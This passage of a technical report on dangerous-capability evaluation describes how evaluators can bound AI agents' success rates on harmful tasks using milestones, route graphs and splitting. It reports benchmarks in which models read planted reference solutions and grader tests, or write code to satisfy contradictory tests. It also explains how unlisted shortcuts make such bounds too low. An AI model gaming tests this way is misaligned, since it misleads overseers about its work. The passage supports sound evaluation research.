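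The three tasks show that a milestone stated in general terms, such as "the agent is inside the network", is more likely to be unavoidable than one that names a program or technique. But the agent will usually pass the general milestone more often, which makes the bound weaker.

### Do successful agents converge?

If agents that succeed nearly always do the same things, it might be safe in practice to treat milestones as unavoidable, even without a proof. Lee (2026) tested this in *Capable but Unreliable* on Toolathlon, a benchmark where agents work with ordinary software such as calendars, spreadsheets and online shops. Twenty-two models each attempted 108 tasks three times, using a collection of 604 tools.

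For each task, Lee defined a common tool set as the tools that appear in more than half of the successful runs. He compared pairs of runs by their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tools both runs used divided by the number that at least one of them used. On 58% of tasks, the average similarity between successful runs was above 0.6, which Lee counts as a strong common path, or "canonical path".

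That threshold is well below full agreement. Two runs that use four tools each and share three of them have a similarity of 0.6, even though each used a tool the other didn't. The rule for the common set is also loose, since it can include a tool that almost half of the successful runs didn't use. Lee says he doesn't claim these tools are necessary. He got similar results when he repeated the main analysis with cutoffs from 40% to 70%, but an unavoidable step would have to appear in every successful run.

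Tool names are also a rough guide to milestones. Two runs can open the same spreadsheet with the same tool and work out quite different things, or get the same number from different tools. The measure also ignores order.

Leaving the common path predicted failure. Lee compared successful and failed runs within 488 model-task pairs where the model succeeded in some of its three runs and failed in others. Comparing runs within a pair holds the model's ability and the task's difficulty fixed. To avoid circularity, he defined each model's common tool set using only runs from other model families. Successful runs were closer to the common set by 0.060 on average (95% interval 0.043 to 0.077), which corresponds to about 5.3 percentage points in success rate.

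If the common tools were unavoidable, runs without them would never succeed, and the effect would be much larger. In about 40% of the pairs, the successful runs were no closer to the common set than the failed ones. On a subway-planning task, successful runs were on average 0.115 further from the common set than failed runs. On a task about iPad prices for education, agents succeeded 68% of the time even though the average similarity between their successful runs was only 0.377.

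Lee interprets the link between unusual tool choices and failure as causal, on the assumption that the randomness in a model's sampling is unrelated to whether a run would succeed. That is plausible for the random numbers used in sampling, but the agents' tool choices were not assigned at random. An agent that misreads a table may both try unusual tools and fail, without the tools causing the failure. Lee acknowledges that he can't rule out such a hidden cause. He found no significant difference between the first halves of successful and failed runs, and takes this as evidence of gradual drift. The result would be the same if agents got into trouble first and then tried other tools.

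He estimates that restarting the third of runs furthest from the common path, three quarters of the way through, would raise their success rate by 8.8 points. This figure comes from a statistical model, since he didn't restart any runs. Even a correct estimate would show that the common path is a good one to follow without showing that it is the only one.

Successful runs may well take the same route even when others exist. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text and code, so they may share habits and blind spots. In this study they also had the same tools. A route that agents rarely take may not show up among a few successes. If a route accounts for 5% of successes, there is a 36% chance that it won't appear in twenty of them, even if the runs are independent.

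Lee could define common tool sets for only 74 of the 108 tasks. The other 34 each had fewer than three successes in about 66 runs, a success rate of roughly 3% or less. The study therefore provides little evidence about convergence on tasks where success is rare, which are the tasks where evaluators most need milestone estimates.

### Grounds for calling a milestone unavoidable

The strongest ground for treating a milestone as unavoidable is logical necessity, meaning that the milestone follows from the goal itself or from mathematics. No agent can fix bugs A, B and C without fixing bug A, and no thief can empty a bank account without at least one withdrawal or transfer. These claims hold for every model and tool, so the evaluator doesn't have to revisit them when a better agent appears. But such milestones are often so close to the goal that testing them takes almost as much work as testing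 the whole task.

The environment can also enforce a milestone. For example, a network may have a single gateway, or a payment system may refuse any transfer that a second person hasn't approved. The milestone is unavoidable as long as the barrier works and covers every way in. Evaluators can check this by inspecting the configuration, having people attack the barrier, and watching what agents do. They also need to confirm that the barrier exists where the agent or attacker would operate. A test network with one gateway supports a bound for that network, but a real company may have a forgotten remote-access account that bypasses the gateway.

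Observed regularity is the weakest ground for treating a milestone as unavoidable. In planning research, *From domain-landmark graph learning to problem-landmark graph generation* (Pérez-Corral, Garrido and Sebastia, 2025) presents a method that learns relationships between landmarks from many example tasks and stores them in a probabilistic graph. A planner can use such patterns to decide what to try first, because a wrong guess usually only wastes time. In a safety case, a wrong guess makes the upper bound too low, and the sample lacks the runs that would expose the error. An evaluator can still use regularities to pick out milestones that might be unavoidable, then look for a proof or a barrier that establishes that they are.

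## How can several routes be listed and combined in one estimate?

If a task has no useful unavoidable milestones, an evaluator can still measure several routes at once by replacing the chain of milestones with a graph. The graph consists of states a run can be in, such as "has an employee's password", and transitions between them. Each transition has a rate, which is the share of runs in the first state that reach the second before any other state on the graph. A milestone estimate uses the simplest such graph, a single line.

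A graph takes much less testing than a list of separate routes. Suppose a task has ten stages, and an agent can complete each stage in either of two ways, whichever way it completed the previous one. The task then has 1,024 routes but only 21 states to start tests from.

### Finding the routes

One way to find routes is to have several people solve the task without seeing one another's solutions. For *ElderBench*, a benchmark of smartphone tasks suggested by older adults, Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had annotators carry out 119 of the tasks on real phones. They recorded several valid ways of doing each task to avoid depending on a single reference solution. For a hacking task, the experts should have different backgrounds, because people who took the same courses will tend to think of the same weaknesses.

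Routes can also be listed from successful runs. In *AGENTLENS*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) merged passing runs by eight models on 60 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They required at least five passing runs per task, and 13 tasks had too few, although more than half of all runs passed. If an agent succeeds in 0.1% of runs, collecting five successes takes 5,000 runs on average.

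For such tasks, the evaluator can collect successes from a stronger model, or from the same agent on an easier variant with a hint or a longer time limit. These runs show which routes exist, but the evaluator still has to measure the rates by running the tested agent on the original task. The evaluator should also check that each route works on the original task, since making a task easier can open a route that is otherwise closed.

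Language models can propose routes too. *DYNSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) prompts a model for several plans that take different approaches, and discards any plan that uses a nonexistent tool or has circular dependencies. It then keeps only the milestones that appear in a majority of the remaining plans. This is a reasonable way to find steps that most solutions share, but it can miss less common routes. If three of five plans for the birthday party bake a cake and two buy one, the majority rule drops the option of buying one. An evaluator who wants a complete list of routes should keep every valid plan.

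If the environment can be modelled, a program can search for routes systematically. *Multi-Mission Tool Bench* (2025) starts with dependencies between tools that were identified by hand, then uses an algorithm to generate the tool sequences that satisfy them. Given four tools and a request to make a presentation about popular films, the algorithm finds five candidate paths.

*DetourBench* (2026) restricts each task to a fixed set of states and actions so that an exhaustive search can find the shortest solution. The paper notes that an author's solution shows that a task can be solved but doesn't rule out a shorter route. The search can rule one out only if the agent has no actions outside the model, as in a simulated network with a fixed menu of actions. The same condition applies to a planner's proof that a fact is a landmark.

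### Deciding when two runs are in the same state

Once the evaluator has the routes, they merge equivalent states. *Back to the Definition* (2026), which uses graphs to train agents, does this in one of two ways. If the environment provides a text description of its state, the method merges states with identical descriptions. Otherwise, it converts the records of runs into vectors (lists of numbers that represent their content) and merges those that are similar enough.

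Screens that look almost the same can represent different situations. In an example from the phone benchmark *ColorBench* (2025), tapping "Add to Cart" may barely alter the screen but changes the contents of the cart. *ColorBench* therefore uses a model to look for such changes, followed by a manual check of the graph. Conversely, two agents that read the same files in a different order have different records but may be in equivalent situations. *Optimizing Agentic Workflows using Meta-tools* (2026) relies on domain experts to decide which sequences are equivalent, because the decision depends on what each tool does and is hard to automate.

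Merging can reveal routes that no run has completed. *RewardFlow* (2026) notes that successful and failed runs often pass through the same states. If one run gets from A to C and then fails, while another gets from B to C and succeeds, the graph contains a route from A through C to the goal. The graph can therefore give an estimate above zero even when every whole-task run has failed.

The evaluator also marks the goal states, which should include every situation in which the harm has occurred, however the agent caused it. All other endings, including running out of time, count as failure. The data must include failed runs, because they determine the rates. Sahoo and colleagues built their graphs only from passing runs, which suits their purpose of recognising good solutions. But every path in such a graph ends in success, so rates calculated from it would give a success probability of 100%.

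### From transition rates to a success probability

To measure the rates, the evaluator starts a batch of runs from each state and records where each run goes next. If a run reaches the goal without passing through another listed state, it counts as a direct transition to the goal, even if nobody had listed that transition.

Let $p(i \to j)$ be the rate from state $i$ to state $j$, and let $V(i)$ be the probability that a run in state $i$ eventually succeeds. Then

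$$V(i) = \sum_j p(i \to j)\,V(j), \qquad V(\text{goal}) = 1, \quad V(\text{failure}) = 0.$$

The evaluator starts at the goal and works backwards. It calculates each state's success probability by multiplying the transition rate to each possible next state by that next state's success probability, then adding the results.

Take a task with three intermediate states and these rates:

| From | To A | To B | To C | To the goal | Fails |
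|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.3 | 0.2 | – | – | 0.5 |
| A | – | – | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| B | – | – | 0.5 | – | 0.5 |
| C | – | – | – | 0.4 | 0.6 |

State C leads straight to the goal in 40% of runs, so $V(C) = 0.4$. The other values follow:

$$V(A) = 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.09$$

$$V(B) = 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$$

$$V(\text{Start}) = 0.3 \times 0.09 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.067$$

The whole-task success rate is 6.7%. An evaluator who counted only the planned route, from Start through A to the goal, would have reported 0.3 × 0.05 = 1.5%. The route through A and C adds 1.2 percentage points, and the route through B and C adds 4. The three contributions sum to the whole-task rate because each run follows only one path through the graph.

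An agent may also go back to an earlier state. Suppose that 40% of runs still go straight from C to the goal, but that another 20%, which used to fail there, now return to A. Then $V(A)$ depends on $V(C)$ and $V(C)$ depends on $V(A)$, so the evaluator has to solve the two equations together, and the total rises to 6.9%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which applies this kind of model to agents, gives a general formula by Kemeny and Snell:

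$$V = (I - Q)^{-1} R.$$

Here $Q$ is the table of rates between states where the run is still going, $R$ lists the rates from those states to the goal, and $I$ is the identity matrix.

### When it matters how a run reached a state

The recursion uses one value for C, whether a run arrived from A or from B. This requires that success from a state not depend on how the run reached it. Agents can easily violate this condition because they choose each action based on their whole history of actions and observations, as *Divergent Paths* (2026) explains. Two runs may reach C with the same files and passwords but different plans or different amounts of time left.

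Suppose runs that reach C from A succeed 10% of the time, and runs that reach it from B succeed 49% of the time. In whole-task runs, 3% of all runs reach C from A and 10% reach it from B. The average success rate at C is then

$$\frac{0.03 \times 0.10 + 0.10 \times 0.49}{0.13} = 0.4,$$

the same as before. With this average, the recursion still gives the correct total of 6.7%. It overstates the route through A and C by 0.9 points and understates the route through B and C by the same amount.

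The total is wrong when the evaluator's starting points at C have a different mix of histories from the agent's arrivals there in whole-task runs. If all the starting points come from runs through A, the estimate is 2.8%, and if they all come from runs through B, it is 7.9%. Even an evaluator who uses the agent's own transcripts can get the mix wrong. A hundred test runs from A and a hundred from B would produce about 10 transcripts at C through A and 50 through B, so 17% of the pool would come through A, compared with 23% in whole-task runs. The resulting estimate would be 7.0%, which is a small error, but the evaluator can avoid it by weighting the transcripts to match the whole-task mix.

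The more general remedy is to split the state in two, "C reached from A" and "C reached from B", and measure each separately. This gives the correct total and the correct contribution of each route. *SALT* (2025), another training method, uses an adjustable version of this, defining a state as the agent's last few actions and the results it saw. Including more of the history makes the states more specific, so fewer runs share each one. With ten possible action-result pairs, for example, there would be ten states with a history of one pair and a thousand with a history of three.

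An evaluator can test whether a split is needed. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* compares a model that predicts the next state from the current one with a model that also uses the previous state. In 15 simulated datasets where the previous state mattered, this comparison detected the problem every time, while a test based only on how long successful runs took never did. If the comparison detects a problem, the paper recommends dividing the data or redefining the states. The method has only been validated on simulated and controlled data, and this comparison can't rule out that something before the previous state affects a run's chances of success.

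### How benchmarks score more than one route

Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 use graphs that allow more than one route, but they use them to score runs, not to estimate the probability of a rare success. In ElderBench, Zhan and colleagues merge the human demonstrations for each task into a graph. An agent succeeds if its actions follow the arrows to the final state and it then declares the task finished. Taps may be up to 50 pixels off.

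Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 76% of the tasks tested in live apps but only 16% of those scored against graphs. Zhan and colleagues say that part of the difference may arise because every action scored against a graph must match an arrow in it, while an agent in a live app can recover by another path. The two sets also contain different tasks and apps, so the results don't show how many valid solutions the graphs rejected. An evaluator who wants a success rate can avoid this problem by letting each run finish and checking whether it reached the goal.

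Sahoo and colleagues score runs from 0 to 100, based on how closely a run matches other passing runs and whether it explores, makes changes and tests them in a sensible order. A score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% chance of success. They call 10.7% of the passing runs "lucky passes", with problems such as blind retries or missing checks. Whether a pass was lucky matters to someone choosing a programming assistant, but a lucky pass on a hacking task still counts in full towards the whole-task success rate.

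CORE, a 2025 benchmark by Michelakis and colleagues, checks whether a sequence of tool calls is allowed by tracing it, one call at a time, through a graph called an automaton. According to *DetourBench*, people verify the set of acceptable paths by hand, and CORE then scores features such as the correctness and order of the calls, harmful calls, and efficiency. The check can show that a run took an approved route, but not how often an agent would take that route.

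A judge model can also assess routes that aren't on any graph. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested judge models on 54 plans that human annotators had marked as correct but different from the reference solution. Gemini 3 Pro's verdicts matched the annotators' on 92.6% of the plans, Claude Sonnet 4.5's on 94.4% and GPT-5's on 96.3%. With only 54 cases, the true rate for Gemini 3 Pro could be anywhere from 82% to 97%.

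All 54 plans were correct, so a judge that approved everything would have scored 100%. On a larger set of 720 cases, nearly a quarter of the plans that Claude Sonnet 4.5 approved were wrong according to the annotators. The judges were also given the reference solutions. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro's agreement on the larger set fell from 92% to 81%, which is a problem for an evaluator who wants to recognise routes that nobody has written down. Sun and colleagues judged plans without running them, so even a perfect judge would have shown only that a plan should work.

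### What a graph costs

A graph spreads the evaluator's runs over more states. With 400 runs, 100 from each of the four states in the example, the estimate of 6.7% has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. This is no better than 400 runs of the whole task would give, although runs that start partway through may be shorter. If every transition rate were a tenth as high, the success rate would be about 0.02%, and the standard deviation would be about 0.026 percentage points with the graph and 0.071 with whole-task runs. The graph therefore helps when success is rare, although its standard deviation in this example is still larger than the success rate.

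With 20 states instead of four, each would get only 20 runs, and a transition with a rate of 10% would have a 12% chance of never appearing. Some methods deal with this by giving unseen transitions a small positive rate. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* adds one to every count, which barely changes the estimate when success is common but can make it far too high when success is rare. With 100 runs from Start in the four-state graph, a direct transition from Start to the goal would get a rate of 1/106, or 0.9%, even if no run had made it. If the true success rate is 0.02%, this transition alone makes the estimate more than 40 times too high.

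Mistakes in recognising states can do similar damage. Suppose a faulty check records 1% of runs as having reached C when they had failed. In the original example, this adds 0.4 percentage points to a rate of 6.7%. In the version with lower rates, it adds 0.04 points, which is twice the true rate. The evaluator can catch many such mistakes by continuing runs from the supposed state and seeing what the agent can do.

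Like a list of routes, a graph built from observed runs leaves out unseen routes, so even if its rates are right, its total is a lower bound on the whole-task success rate. In the earlier example of a task with four milestones and a rare shortcut, the total from a graph that missed the shortcut would be too low by a factor of 51. Measured rates also have sampling error, so the evaluator should report a figure somewhat below the total, such as a 95% lower limit. With 100 runs from each state of the four-state graph, that limit is about 4.5%.

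## How can success by unlisted routes be bounded?

A route graph gives a lower bound on an agent's success rate, but a safety case needs an upper bound. Evaluators often try to get one from a clean record, a set of tests with no successes. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues work out what a clean record from milestone tests proves. Their result depends on a condition they call D1, which includes the single-path assumption.

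Their certificates limit the chance that an agent completes a task within $B$ attempts, where an attempt is one try at one milestone. Take a task with four milestones in which every failure sends the agent back to the start. To reach the goal, the agent has to pass all four in a row. A streak of four can end at any of $B-3$ attempts, and each possible streak has a probability of at most $p_1p_2p_3p_4$, so

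$$P(\text{goal within } B \text{ attempts}) \le (B-3)\,p_1p_2p_3p_4.$$

The evaluator doesn't know the four rates but can bound them from a record with no successes. Suppose the agent failed all ten attempts at each milestone. If all four rates were 8.8%, the probability of forty failures would be 2.5%. Unequal rates can also fit the record, but at the same 97.5% confidence level their product can't exceed $0.088^4$, or about one in 16,600. The agent could make 169 attempts and still have at most a 1% chance of reaching the goal. If it kept its progress after each failure, the limit would be ten attempts.

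DeepMind's bound of one in 2,700 for "Implement paper" comes from the same record, but it is a Bayesian credible bound. An evaluator who starts with uniform priors should be 97.5% sure that the true rate is lower. The figure of one in 16,600 is a confidence bound, which means that the procedure used to calculate it gives too low a figure at most 2.5% of the time, whatever the true rates are.

Neither figure holds without D1. Suppose the agent also has a shortcut that succeeds in 0.5% of complete trials, as in the earlier example. The milestone tests could produce the same clean record, and the certificate would still allow 166 complete trials at a risk of 1%, but in that many trials the shortcut alone would succeed at least once with a probability of 56%. (The certificate also relies on the untested transport assumption.)

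Whole-task runs don't need D1, because each one can reveal a success by any route. But forty clean whole-task runs bound the success rate at only 8.8%. The arithmetic is the same as for the milestones, except that the evaluator has one rate of 8.8% instead of four to multiply. In general, $N$ clean runs give a bound of about $3.7/N$ at 97.5% confidence, so a bound of one in 2,700 would take about 9,960 clean runs. At $3 a run, that would cost about $30,000. If each run took ten hours, it would take nearly 100,000 hours of agent time.

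### Why more milestone tests don't help

If $U_C$ is an upper bound on success by the planned route and $U_O$ is an upper bound on success by all other routes, then

$$P(S) \le U_C + U_O.$$

Milestone tests can reduce only $U_C$. If forty milestone tests and forty whole-task runs all fail, $U_C$ is 0.006% and $U_O$ is 8.8%. Each bound holds with 97.5% confidence, so both hold together with at least 95%. If the evaluator ran a hundred times as many milestone tests, $U_C$ would fall almost to zero, but the total would still be 8.8%.

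The sum is slightly worse than the bound from the whole-task runs alone, because those runs also cover the planned route. Milestone tests therefore lower the upper bound on $P(S)$ only if the evaluator has a better way to bound success by the other routes. An unavoidable milestone provides one, because every route has to pass it.

Evaluators can also get a bound from runs they already do. Tests of the first milestone start at the beginning of the task, so each one counts as a whole-task run if the evaluator lets it continue to the time limit and checks whether it reached the goal. If none of ten such runs succeeds by an unlisted route, the upper bound on the rate of such successes is 31%. This bound is weak, but it takes little extra work to get.

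Shorter runs can give a tighter bound on success by quick routes. With 1,000 hours of agent time, an evaluator can do a hundred ten-hour runs, which bound the success rate at 3.6% if they all fail. A thousand one-hour runs would lower the bound to 0.37% if they all fail, but only for success within the first hour. Short runs are a good way to look for shortcuts, but they can't rule out an unlisted route that takes longer.

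### How many successes use a route nobody has seen?

Once an agent has succeeded several times, an evaluator can estimate how often its future successes will use a new route. Suppose it has succeeded 20 times by six routes, which it used 8, 5, 4, 1, 1 and 1 times. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of routes used exactly once divided by the number of successes. Here that is 3/20, so about 15% of future successes should use a route that isn't among the six.

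We can see why by setting aside one success at a time and checking whether any of the other 19 used the same route. This is true for the 17 successes on the three common routes, but not for the three that each used a route of their own. The next success should therefore use a route not seen so far about 3 times in 20.

If the 20 successes come from whole-task runs of the agent being tested, those runs already measure its success rate across all routes, so the evaluator doesn't need this estimate. The estimate is more useful when the successes come from a stronger model or an easier version of the task, and the evaluator has used them to build a route graph. If the graph misses 15% of successes, the evaluator can divide the graph's total by 0.85, which raises 0.02% to about 0.024%.

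That correction assumes that unlisted routes account for the same share of both agents' successes. But a weaker agent that can't manage any of the common routes might get nearly all of its few successes through a shortcut that the stronger agent never needed.

The estimate is also very noisy when there are few successes. In the example, the number of routes seen once could easily have been one or six instead of three, which would have made the share 5% or 30%. After a single success the estimate is always 100%. With no successes it is 0/0, so the method gives no information when evaluators most want an upper bound.

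The Good–Turing estimate also depends on what counts as a different route. For the three successes on the "turtle" challenge, it is 100% (3/3) if they count as three routes and zero if they count as one.

### Comparing two experts' lists

An evaluator who has observed no successes can still ask experts for routes and then estimate how many the experts missed. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and then check what share of a second catch is marked. If half is marked, the first catch was probably about half of the population.

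Suppose one expert lists eight routes through a task and another, working separately, lists six, four of which are also on the first list. The first expert found four of the second expert's six routes. If that expert finds two thirds of all routes, there must be 12 in total:

$$\frac{8 \times 6}{4} = 12.$$

Together the experts listed ten different routes, so about two are missing. The estimate is rough with lists this short. The estimated total would have been 16 if the experts had shared three routes, and just under 10 if they had shared five.

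Even knowing exactly how many routes are missing would not bound the probability that an agent succeeds by one of them. For example, the ten listed routes might account for success in 0.01% of runs, and one of the two missing routes for success in 0.5%.

The calculation also assumes that the second expert is as likely to list a route the first expert missed as one the first expert listed, which is false if the two have similar training. Suppose that people in their field know 12 routes through a task and that another 50 exist. If each expert lists a random selection of the 12, lists of eight and six will share four routes on average, which is what the evaluator saw. The formula then gives a total of 12, however many routes are unknown to the field.

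If the agent has succeeded a few times, the evaluator can compare those successes with the combined list. If 17 of 20 successes followed a listed route, for example, the list covers about 85% of successes, with a 95% confidence interval from 62% to 97%. This estimate weights each route by how often the agent uses it. The test is fair only if the experts wrote their lists before anyone looked at the runs.

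### Planting shortcuts

An evaluator can also plant shortcuts in a task and see how many a search finds, much as software testers add known bugs to a program. Suppose the evaluator plants ten shortcuts, and a search team finds eight of them, along with four that nobody planted. If the team finds natural shortcuts as easily as planted ones, there were probably five natural ones, and it missed one. Like a comparison of expert lists, this method estimates the number of routes but not how often an agent would use them.

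Tests can measure how often agents use an available shortcut. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) describes a benchmark in which each of 89 programming tasks has an extra folder containing the reference solution and the tests that will grade the agent's work. A note in the folder says that agents shouldn't explore it. Software records every time the agent opens one of the planted files, so the evaluator doesn't need a judge to decide whether the agent cheated. Five models attempted each task once under each of five prompts. The table shows how often two of the models used the planted files.

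| Prompt | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 34.5% | 47.7% |
| General warning against unintended solutions | 15.9% | 59.8% |
| Explicit ban on reading the folder | 0% | 16.3% |

Rates like these can help an evaluator estimate how much a known kind of shortcut contributes to an agent's success rate. Suppose 2% of real targets have an exposed password, the agent uses it in 34.5% of runs where there is one, and the password is always enough to reach the goal. This route then adds about 0.7 percentage points to the agent's success rate. The evaluator can obtain both percentages without waiting for a success on the original task.

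But Roth and colleagues observe only the shortcuts they planted. A run that exploits some other weakness counts as not cheating, so they describe their rates as lower bounds on cheating. They also tested four of the models on a benchmark whose tasks an agent can pass only by writing code to satisfy contradictory tests, and the models did so 78% to 100% of the time. On another cheating benchmark the rate was at most 2%. GLM-5.2 used the planted files more often than the other three models but was the least likely of the four to cheat on the tasks with contradictory tests. How often an agent uses planted files is therefore a poor guide to how readily it will find a different kind of shortcut.

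A low rate doesn't show that an agent can't find the shortcut. The folder was equally easy to find under every prompt, yet GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 34.5% to zero when the prompt ruled it out. An attacker wouldn't include that instruction, so an evaluator who wants to know what an agent could find should plant shortcuts without warning against them. The evaluator should keep those runs separate from the ones that measure natural routes, because an agent that finds a planted shortcut may stop looking for anything else.

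The timing of these shortcuts supports using many short runs. Among agents that opened a planted file in runs with the general warning, half first opened one within the first quarter of the run. Agents may not find less obvious shortcuts as early.

### Splitting runs by a measure of progress

Splitting methods don't need a list of routes. The evaluator starts many runs, pauses them from time to time, scores their progress, and copies the promising ones. Like milestone tests, this shifts effort towards the later parts of a task. But the score doesn't have to follow a fixed sequence of steps, and a run that reaches the goal counts as a success whatever route it took.

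Højmark and colleagues suggested one such method, weighted ensemble sampling, as a possible replacement for milestones. Each run has a weight, the share of ordinary runs it represents. Suppose an evaluator starts 100 runs with a weight of 1% each. At the first pause, 98 have made little progress and two have made a lot. The evaluator continues with 50 runs from each group, copying the two promising runs and dropping some of the others. The 50 low-progress runs share a weight of 98%, or 1.96% each, and the 50 promising ones share 2%, or 0.04% each. If five of the promising runs reach the goal and none of the others do, the estimated success rate is 5 × 0.04% = 0.2%.

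This estimate is unbiased whatever progress measure the evaluator uses. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) prove this for text generation in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. Copying and dropping runs leaves the total weight of each group unchanged, and every run continues with the model's ordinary probabilities. The method therefore doesn't need the single-path assumption.

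An unbiased estimate can still be far from the true success rate nearly every time. Suppose each low-progress run in the example has a 0.5% chance of succeeding by a shortcut. The shortcut then adds 0.49 percentage points to the true success rate, making it 0.69%. But there is a 78% chance that none of the 50 low-progress runs succeeds this way, in which case the evaluator reports about 0.2%. In the other 22% of cases, each success by the shortcut adds 1.96 points, so the estimate is at least three times the true rate.

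Ordinary sampling would have been more likely to reveal the shortcut. A hundred ordinary runs have a 61% chance of missing it. Splitting raises this to 78% because it moves half of the runs to states that look more promising.

Applying the method to agents also requires copying the whole situation at each pause. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026), which uses splitting to study failures in communication networks, saves the simulator's complete state whenever a run reaches a new level. For an agent, this would include its transcript, files and running programs. An evaluator can copy a simulated network, but not a live website or a conversation with a real person.

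Liu and colleagues tested weighted ensembles on text generation, not on agents with tools. In one experiment, a small model that writes children's stories continued a harmless opening. The rare event was a toxic continuation, which had a probability of about one in 80,000. The researchers made 40 estimates for each progress measure. The last column shows each measure's efficiency relative to ordinary sampling, which has a value of 1.

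| How the method grouped unfinished stories | Estimates of exactly zero | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 91% | 0.18 |
| By how toxic the text was so far | 6% | 0.38 |
| By the model's internal activity, then by toxicity | 3% | 2.16 |

About 84% of the time, ordinary sampling with the same budget would find no toxic story. Grouping by toxicity alone nearly always found some, but its estimates varied so much that ordinary sampling would have needed only 38% as many samples for the same accuracy. The efficiency figures are rough, because a few extreme values among 40 estimates can change them a lot.

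Toxicity is a poor measure early on because most stories start harmlessly, including those that later turn toxic. Milestone counts have the same weakness. An agent on an unplanned route may pass no milestones until it reaches the goal, so the method will tend to drop it in favour of agents on the planned route.

### When splitting misses a second route

This problem is well known in molecular simulation. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, studied a simulated particle that moves at random between two valleys connected by an upper and a lower channel. They wanted to estimate the probability that the particle reaches the second valley before falling back into the first.

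The researchers used adaptive multilevel splitting, which *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models. They start 100 copies of the particle and let each move until it falls back or reaches the goal. They then replace the copy that made the least progress with a duplicate of one that got further. The duplicate starts where the original passed the discarded copy and moves at random from there. Each replacement multiplies the running estimate by 99/100, so after 458 replacements it is about 1%. The process stops when every copy has passed the highest level of progress. The final estimate is the running estimate times the share of copies that reached the goal.

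Bréhier and colleagues proved that this method is also unbiased, whatever progress measure is used. They then compared several measures. In the hardest case they report in detail, the particle reached the second valley with a probability of about 6.2 in 100 billion, and about 74% of its successes went through the upper channel.

When progress was measured by how far right the particle had moved, 99% of the estimates above zero came only from the lower channel. These averaged 1.8 in 100 billion, less than a third of the true probability. Only 0.04% came entirely from the upper channel, but they averaged about 14,000 in 100 billion. Someone who repeated the procedure a hundred times would have a 96% chance of seeing none of these upper-channel estimates, so their average would probably be much too low.

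A margin of error calculated from the same hundred estimates would not reveal this problem. The large estimates account for most of the true variation, so without them the margin is far too narrow. The method is unbiased, but it looks biased in any practical number of repetitions. Bréhier and colleagues call this "apparent bias", a term they take from earlier work on splitting by Glasserman and colleagues.

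The hundred copies within one estimate are not independent chances to find the upper channel. In 97% to 99% of the estimates above zero, all the successful copies used the same channel. In another run, with 20 copies, all the final copies descended from two of the originals. An evaluator who sees 50 successful agents at the end of a splitting procedure should therefore check how many separate runs they came from.

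Bréhier and colleagues largely solved the problem by measuring progress as the particle's distance from its starting point. About half of the non-zero estimates then came from each channel, and the margin of error on the upper channel's contribution was about 39 times narrower. They also tested a landscape that could have either one path or two. All four of their progress measures performed about equally well with one path, but measuring movement to the right worked much worse than the other three when there were two. The probability of success was about the same in both cases, so the difficulty came from the second path rather than from the rarity of success.

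The best progress measure would be the agent's probability of eventual success from its current state. But an evaluator who could calculate this would already know the whole-task success rate, which is that probability at the start of the task. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, add that training a model to predict this probability is also difficult when success is rare. If success occurs once in a million runs, the evaluator needs about a million runs to get one positive example.

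Their own method alters the model's weights, rather than using splitting, to make the rare event common. It then corrects the count for how much more likely the altered model was to produce each output. For one group of events with probabilities below one in ten million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included. The models were small, and the experiments involved only text.

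The altered model can also miss a route. Yang and colleagues warn that training may lead the model to favor the easiest ways of producing the event and neglect others. Suppose the original model succeeds by each of two routes once in 100,000 runs. If the altered model takes the first route in half of its runs but the second only once in a million, nearly every batch of a thousand runs will give an estimate of about one in 100,000, which is half the true rate. The observed successes would all look consistent with that estimate.

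Bréhier and colleagues recommend repeating the splitting procedure with several progress measures, and increasing the number of repetitions until the confidence intervals overlap. An evaluator testing an agent might measure progress by the number of milestones it has passed, by the access it has gained, and by a judge model's forecast of success, then compare the resulting estimates. If the estimates disagree, at least one is unreliable. Getting the intervals to overlap can take a great deal of computing. In Bréhier and colleagues' simulations of a particle, six million repetitions were not enough in the case where the particle had the lowest chance of success.

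Agreement between the measures isn't proof, since they may all give low scores to the same unplanned route. No measure helps with a route that shows no sign of working until it succeeds, such as suddenly recalling the right password. The evaluator can't tell which runs to copy, so the upper bound on success by that route is still about 3.7 divided by the number of clean whole-task runs.
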